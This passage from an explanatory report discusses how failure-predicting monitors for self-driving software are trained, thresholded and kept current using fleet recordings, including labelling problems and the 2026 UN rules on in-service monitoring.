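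Marques and colleagues set separate thresholds for dangerous and safe paths. This is essential because an error guarantee across all windows reveals little about how well a monitor detects failures. In the ten-hour example, a monitor that never raised an alarm would miss every failure but easily meet a 5% limit on overall errors. When the researchers used one threshold for both groups, the share of dangerous paths they caught fell to 70.9% and 66.7%.

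Exchangeability is hard to satisfy with driving data. Hundreds of frames from one drive show much the same situation, so they don't count as hundreds of independent examples. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) therefore treats each drive as one example and uses its worst result. This makes the guarantee more credible but greatly reduces the number of examples.

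Retraining the driving model can also violate the assumption, because the new release may fail in different ways. A move to a new city or a new type of failure can violate it too. A limit based on past failures therefore provides little protection against the unknown hazards that a developer most needs a monitor to catch.

The guarantee covers only what the method counts as a miss. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that some conformal methods for object detection check only whether the boxes around detected objects are accurate. These methods can meet their target even when the detector misses a pedestrian completely. To cover missed objects, the developer usually has to adjust the detection threshold, and some detectors can't reach the target at any threshold.

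### Alarms that nobody acts on immediately

False alarms do much less harm when the monitor only selects recordings for people to review later. In the ten-hour example, reviewers would watch about an hour and a half of flagged driving and have an 86% chance of finding the failure. A false alarm would take a few seconds of their time and could not cause a crash, so a monitor that raises far too many false alarms to control the brakes could still be worth running.

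## How fleet data serves both approaches

Reviewers can only watch what a car has saved, and a car can't save everything. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 426 GB per kilometre for a Waymo car driving at 24 km/h, which is about 2.8 GB a second, or 10 TB an hour. Developers therefore have to choose which seconds to keep, and their choice limits what a driving model or a monitor can later learn.

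### From the car to the data centre

Suppose a test car on a freeway approaches a lane closed with cones and doesn't slow down, so the safety driver takes over. The car continuously records its sensor data in a temporary store, where new data replace the oldest. The takeover triggers the car to copy part of the stored data before newer data overwrite it.

How many seconds of data the car should copy depends on how the developer will use them. Kuhn used only the ten seconds before each disengagement, because his monitor had to predict the disengagement from them. To retrain the driving model, a developer also needs the seconds afterwards, when the driver brakes and merges, showing how to handle the situation.

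At Waymo's rate, recording ten seconds on either side of the takeover produces about 57 GB of data. Uploading it over a mobile connection of 50 megabits a second would take two and a half hours. The car can compress the data, send a short summary so that the developer can decide whether to request the rest, or wait to upload it by cable at the depot.

A monitor needs much less data. For one ten-second clip, Kuhn's monitor takes in 500 measurements of the car's motion, 100 planned paths and 70 small difference images. Together these take up less than 11 MB, which the same connection could send in about two seconds. But a developer who kept only these inputs could not use the event to retrain perception or to test whether a later version of the driving model would recognise the cones.

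At the data centre, a person or a program reviews the clip, groups it with similar events and adds a label. The recording can then help cars that have never been near those cones. According to TUM, central storage in the BMW monitor's case lets every vehicle learn from the whole fleet's recordings.

### What each trigger misses

On a test car, disengagements are the most obvious trigger. Kuhn lists typical reasons for automatic disengagements, such as too little distance to another vehicle, low confidence in a detected object or poor sensor data. These checks cover only dangers that engineers thought to measure. A safety driver can respond to any danger, but only if they notice it in time. If the car passes a cyclist too closely while the driver is checking a mirror, the driver won't take over, so the car won't record the event.

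Hard braking is easy to measure and doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. However, it often results from another driver's mistake, and it misses failures where the car should have braked but didn't. Kuhn makes this criticism of an earlier monitor that predicted hard braking three seconds ahead. A Waymo passenger remembers the car speeding up near a construction zone, and a hard-braking trigger would not have saved the data from that event.

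A request for remote assistance marks a scene that was difficult for the car. Since the car sends these requests only when its confidence is low, they will rarely include scenes that it misread with high confidence. The remote agent's answer can also serve as a label, but it may be wrong. In Austin, the agent's "No" would have labelled a school bus with active signals as a vehicle the car could pass.

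A monitor's alarm can also start a recording, and may do so before anything has gone wrong. But the alarm won't trigger on failures that the monitor shares with the driving model, so an archive built from its alarms can look complete while missing a whole type of failure. Reviewers can check for this if some clips are also saved at random.

In shadow mode, a person drives while the driving model receives the sensor data and plans a path, but the model's commands don't reach the steering or the brakes. The car saves a clip when the plan differs enough from what the person does. The threshold could be, for instance, the 10° of steering or 5 km/h that Hecker and colleagues used to define a failure. A developer can collect examples this way from customers' cars without letting an untested model control them.

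Most of the differences will be harmless, because there is often more than one good way to drive. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day and save a clip every ten minutes, the developer receives 600,000 clips a day. Watching 30 seconds of each would take 5,000 hours. Software can rank the clips, but it may rank some real mistakes too low.

Shadow mode also misses mistakes that the human driver and the model both make, such as driving too fast in fog. Because the model never controls the car, the recordings don't contain the situations that its own small errors would have led to. A driverless fleet could run a new release silently alongside the one in control, but this version of shadow mode would have the same limitation.

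### One recording, two training examples

The takeover at the cones can become a training example for the driving model and another for a monitor:

| | For the driving model | For a learned monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Recording** | Full sensor data, before and after the takeover | The monitor's inputs before the takeover |
| **Label** | "This lane is closed", or a path that merges in time | "Failed" |
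| **Source of the label** | An annotator, a simulator or the driver's own path | The takeover |
| **Use** | Correcting a particular error | Recognising that an error is likely |

The monitor's label takes less work to produce because the takeover supplies it and, in Kuhn's approach, the developer doesn't need to know what the system should have done.

Finding the correct action is harder. Stocco and Tonella think it may be impossible to assign a meaningful steering angle from individual images. They suggest recreating the scene in a simulator and having a person drive through it, which is accurate but laborious. An easier option is to copy the angle from the most similar image in the training set, but the label is only approximate. The safety driver's path after the takeover helps, but it starts too late. In a closed lane, for example, it shows how to get out, while a good driver would have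 merged before the cones.

The cheap label does not identify the cause, which an engineer has to know to repair the driving model. A developer who wants to use a recording for both purposes therefore still has to pay for the detailed review.

Normal driving data is even easier to use for a novelty detector, because an autoencoder needs no labels. Stocco and Tonella point out that the same unlabelled images are useless for training their driving model. This is true when the software was driving, since its steering may have been wrong. If a person was driving, the recorded steering can serve as the label, as in imitation learning.

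Kuhn describes an early experiment by Richter and Roy, in which a novelty detector slowed a small radio-controlled car in unfamiliar corridors. They retrained both the detector and the driving model on recordings from these corridors, and the car could then drive faster there without additional collisions. Kuhn cautions that the new corridors often looked drastically different from the old ones, for example because the floor was another colour. New dangers on a road are often small and brief, so a detector might miss them and never start a recording.

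### Cautious takeovers and silent failures

Kuhn acknowledges that some of the disengagements he counted as failures would not have led to a crash. He used them because crashes on test drives are very rare, largely thanks to the safety drivers.

Suppose safety drivers take over 1,000 times, and the car would have driven safely without help in 300 of these cases. A monitor trained on all 1,000 learns partly to predict when safety drivers become nervous. The same data can make the driving model too cautious if its developer treats every takeover as a correction.

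The developer can replay each scene in a simulator without the intervention to see which of the 300 takeovers were necessary. The result depends on how the simulator models other road users' responses, so replay will settle only the clearer cases. The unnecessary takeovers may still be worth keeping under a separate label, since a car that frightens its safety driver will probably frighten passengers too.

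Silent failures cause a different problem, mainly because the monitor has no examples of them among its labelled failures. A test with the same labels can't reveal this gap, and it counts any alarm before a silent failure as a false alarm. The silent failures mislabelled as successes matter less, since they may make up only a tiny share of those clips. If one uneventful clip in 10,000 contains a silent failure, a random sample of 2,549 clips, the number Kuhn used, would probably contain none.

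Developers can look for silent failures in the clips they saved at random, but watching them all takes a long time. One method that Kuhn reviews narrows the search to scenes where people or other relevant objects move unpredictably in places that matter, such as the side of the road. A good driving model may handle such a scene well, but it is a better place to start than an empty street.

### Labels without a safety driver

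In a driverless fleet, no one in the car can mark a failure by taking over, so the developer has to combine several weaker sources of evidence. Sensors can register a collision, a hard stop or a car that has blocked traffic for several minutes. Remote agents, passengers and people outside the company can also report problems. The Austin school district, for example, issued 20 citations, each for a failure by a Waymo car. But these reports can arrive long after the event, and they cover only places where somebody was watching.

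Software can also review every trip the fleet has saved, as Waymo's Critic does, with the advantage of hindsight. A row of cones that was a blur at 150 metres is clear at ten, so the software can use the later images to label the earlier ones. RiskMonitor's labels also came from hindsight. Hindsight doesn't help if the software fails to recognise the cones even at close range.

Driverless recordings do have one advantage over takeovers. Nobody interrupts the failure, so the developer can see how it ended instead of guessing what the car would have done.

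### When a repair makes the label wrong

A label for the driving model can remain correct for years because it describes road conditions, such as a closed lane, that don't depend on which software was driving. The monitor's label records whether the driving model failed, so once the developer has fixed a failure, "failed" describes a model that is no longer in use.

The most direct remedy is to rerun old recordings on the new version. Suppose the developer does this with 6,000 clips and gets these illustrative results:

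| | New version fails | New version succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Old version failed | 200 | 800 |
| Old version succeeded | 30 | 4,970 |

Of the 1,000 clips labelled "failed", 800 now have the wrong label. A monitor that keeps training on the old labels will tend to raise alarms in scenes the new version handles well. It will also learn that the 30 new failures are safe.

For perception, a rerun is fairly simple. The developer gives the new version the same images and compares its output with the correct label. Driving decisions are harder to check. If the new version would have slowed down earlier, the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would have seen, so a simulator has to continue the scene. The rerun also needs an automatic test for failure, because the safety driver took over in reaction to the old version.

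For an internal monitor, the developer has to rerun archived clips through the driving model after retraining, even if their labels stay the same, because retraining changes the signals inside the model. This is possible only if the archive still holds the full sensor data.

The developer also has to keep some failures out of the driving model's training data so that the rerun is a fair test. Suppose the developer has 300 recorded failures at closed lanes and retrains the driving model on 150 of them. The new version still fails in 30 of the other 150, so the monitor has 30 current examples. If the developer reserves 19 of them to set a conformal threshold with a 5% limit on misses, only 11 remain to train the monitor.

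The two uses of the data compete most when failures are scarce. Recordings reserved for the monitor or for testing can't help repair the driving model, and the more successful the repair is, the fewer current failures the monitor can learn from. With only the six ramp closures from Phoenix, each use would have had very few examples.

### Retraining the monitor

Stocco and Tonella tried to keep SelfOracle up to date by retraining it on its own false alarms. They treated an alarm as probably false if the simulated car was driving well, which they measured either by the spread of the driving model's predictions under dropout sampling or by the car's distance from its ideal path.

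They compared two ways of using the images that had caused these alarms. The first duplicated these images and discarded many of the familiar ones. The second gave each image a weight that rose with its reconstruction error, so the monitor learned most from the images it had reconstructed badly. Weighting worked better and did less damage to what the monitor had already learned.

With the best configuration, probable false alarms in sunny weather fell from an average of 149 images to 11. In rain, which was new to both the driving model and the monitor, the detection rate three seconds before a failure rose from 73% to 91%.

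These are large improvements, but the test covered only three simulated tracks and one kind of unfamiliar weather. The driving model also stayed the same throughout, so the study doesn't show that a monitor can keep up with one that changes with every release. Stocco and Tonella mention other problems they didn't try to solve, including how to replace a monitor without interrupting its work and how to test the new one.

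They also warn that the monitor can become too dependent on the driving model, because it learns to accept any abnormal scene that the car happens to get through. This didn't happen in their experiments, but it could become a serious problem over many rounds of retraining.

### A monitor that collects its own training data

The Connected Dependability Cage is a design for linking monitors in the car to the retraining of its perception models. Aslam and colleagues built parts of it into a Volkswagen ID.3 with cameras and lidar. It has two monitors:

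- **The Function Monitor** compares the objects that several perception models report in a zone around the car. The size of the zone depends on the car's speed, steering and braking distance. If the models disagree by more than a set amount, the system is supposed to exclude the one that differs from the majority.
- **The Anomaly Monitor** is a novelty detector. When it flags a scene, the car is supposed to switch to a simpler perception system without machine learning, which groups lidar points and matches them to basic shapes, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

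An alarm from either monitor also starts a recording, which developers can use to retrain the perception models. If the car can't resolve a problem itself, a remote operator can change its settings, stop it or drive it.

The researchers tested the monitors separately in a car park. To test the Function Monitor, they stuck a poster of a car on a box. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model didn't recognise a vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. With only two models there was no majority, so the system could detect that one of them was wrong but not identify which.

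In a test of the Anomaly Monitor, a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The monitor flagged the scene, the car stopped and the system saved a recording. After the researchers used the recording to retrain the perception model, the model classified the person as a pedestrian and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

This demonstrates the whole cycle, from an alarm to an improved model, but the test was very easy because the retrained model only had to recognise a scene much like the one in its new training data. The paper's abstract refers to "extensive vehicle testing", but the evaluation covers two staged scenarios, and the researchers call it qualitative. They had not yet tested the switch to the simpler perception system and reported no detection or false alarm rates.

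The second run also had no emergency stop, because no alarm triggered one. That is an improvement only if the driving model now stops or steers around the person itself, so the order of the updates matters. If the novelty detector learns the new scene before the driving model does, the alarm disappears while the driving model can still fail. Updating the driving model first may cause unnecessary stops until the novelty detector also learns the scene.

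### Rules on in-service monitoring

Regulators use "in-service monitoring" to mean that the manufacturer tracks how its cars perform after release and reports the results. This is broader than a program that raises alarms in the car.

A UN vehicle forum adopted this duty on 24 June 2026 as part of the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must continuously monitor and report real-world performance, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data for oversight. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that manufacturers need a documented safety case, supported by virtual, track and road tests.

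At a March meeting excerpted by GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Fleet data therefore become evidence for regulators as well as training material. This makes silent failures more important, because manufacturers can't report failures they haven't noticed.

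The rules come in two versions because countries have signed different vehicle agreements. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a common standard that binds manufacturers only after a country puts it into its own law. UN Regulation No. 185 sets out how countries that apply it approve vehicles for sale.

WAM expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption, but a summary published with The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives the date as January 2027. The later date fits Regulation No. 185 better because UN Regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption.

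Some practical questions remained open when the forum adopted the rules. In May, the drafting group still listed the practical implementation of in-service monitoring as future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group has also asked for permission to draft amendments to both regulations. China is building on the global regulation to prepare mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

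The United States supported the global regulation but has its own reporting rules. NHTSA began requiring crash reports for automated vehicles in 2021, and manufacturers must also report safety defects that lead to a recall. None of Waymo's autumn incursions into closed lanes caused a collision, so a rule limited to crashes would not have covered them. Whether in-service monitoring would alert regulators to such events sooner depends on what each country requires manufacturers to report.
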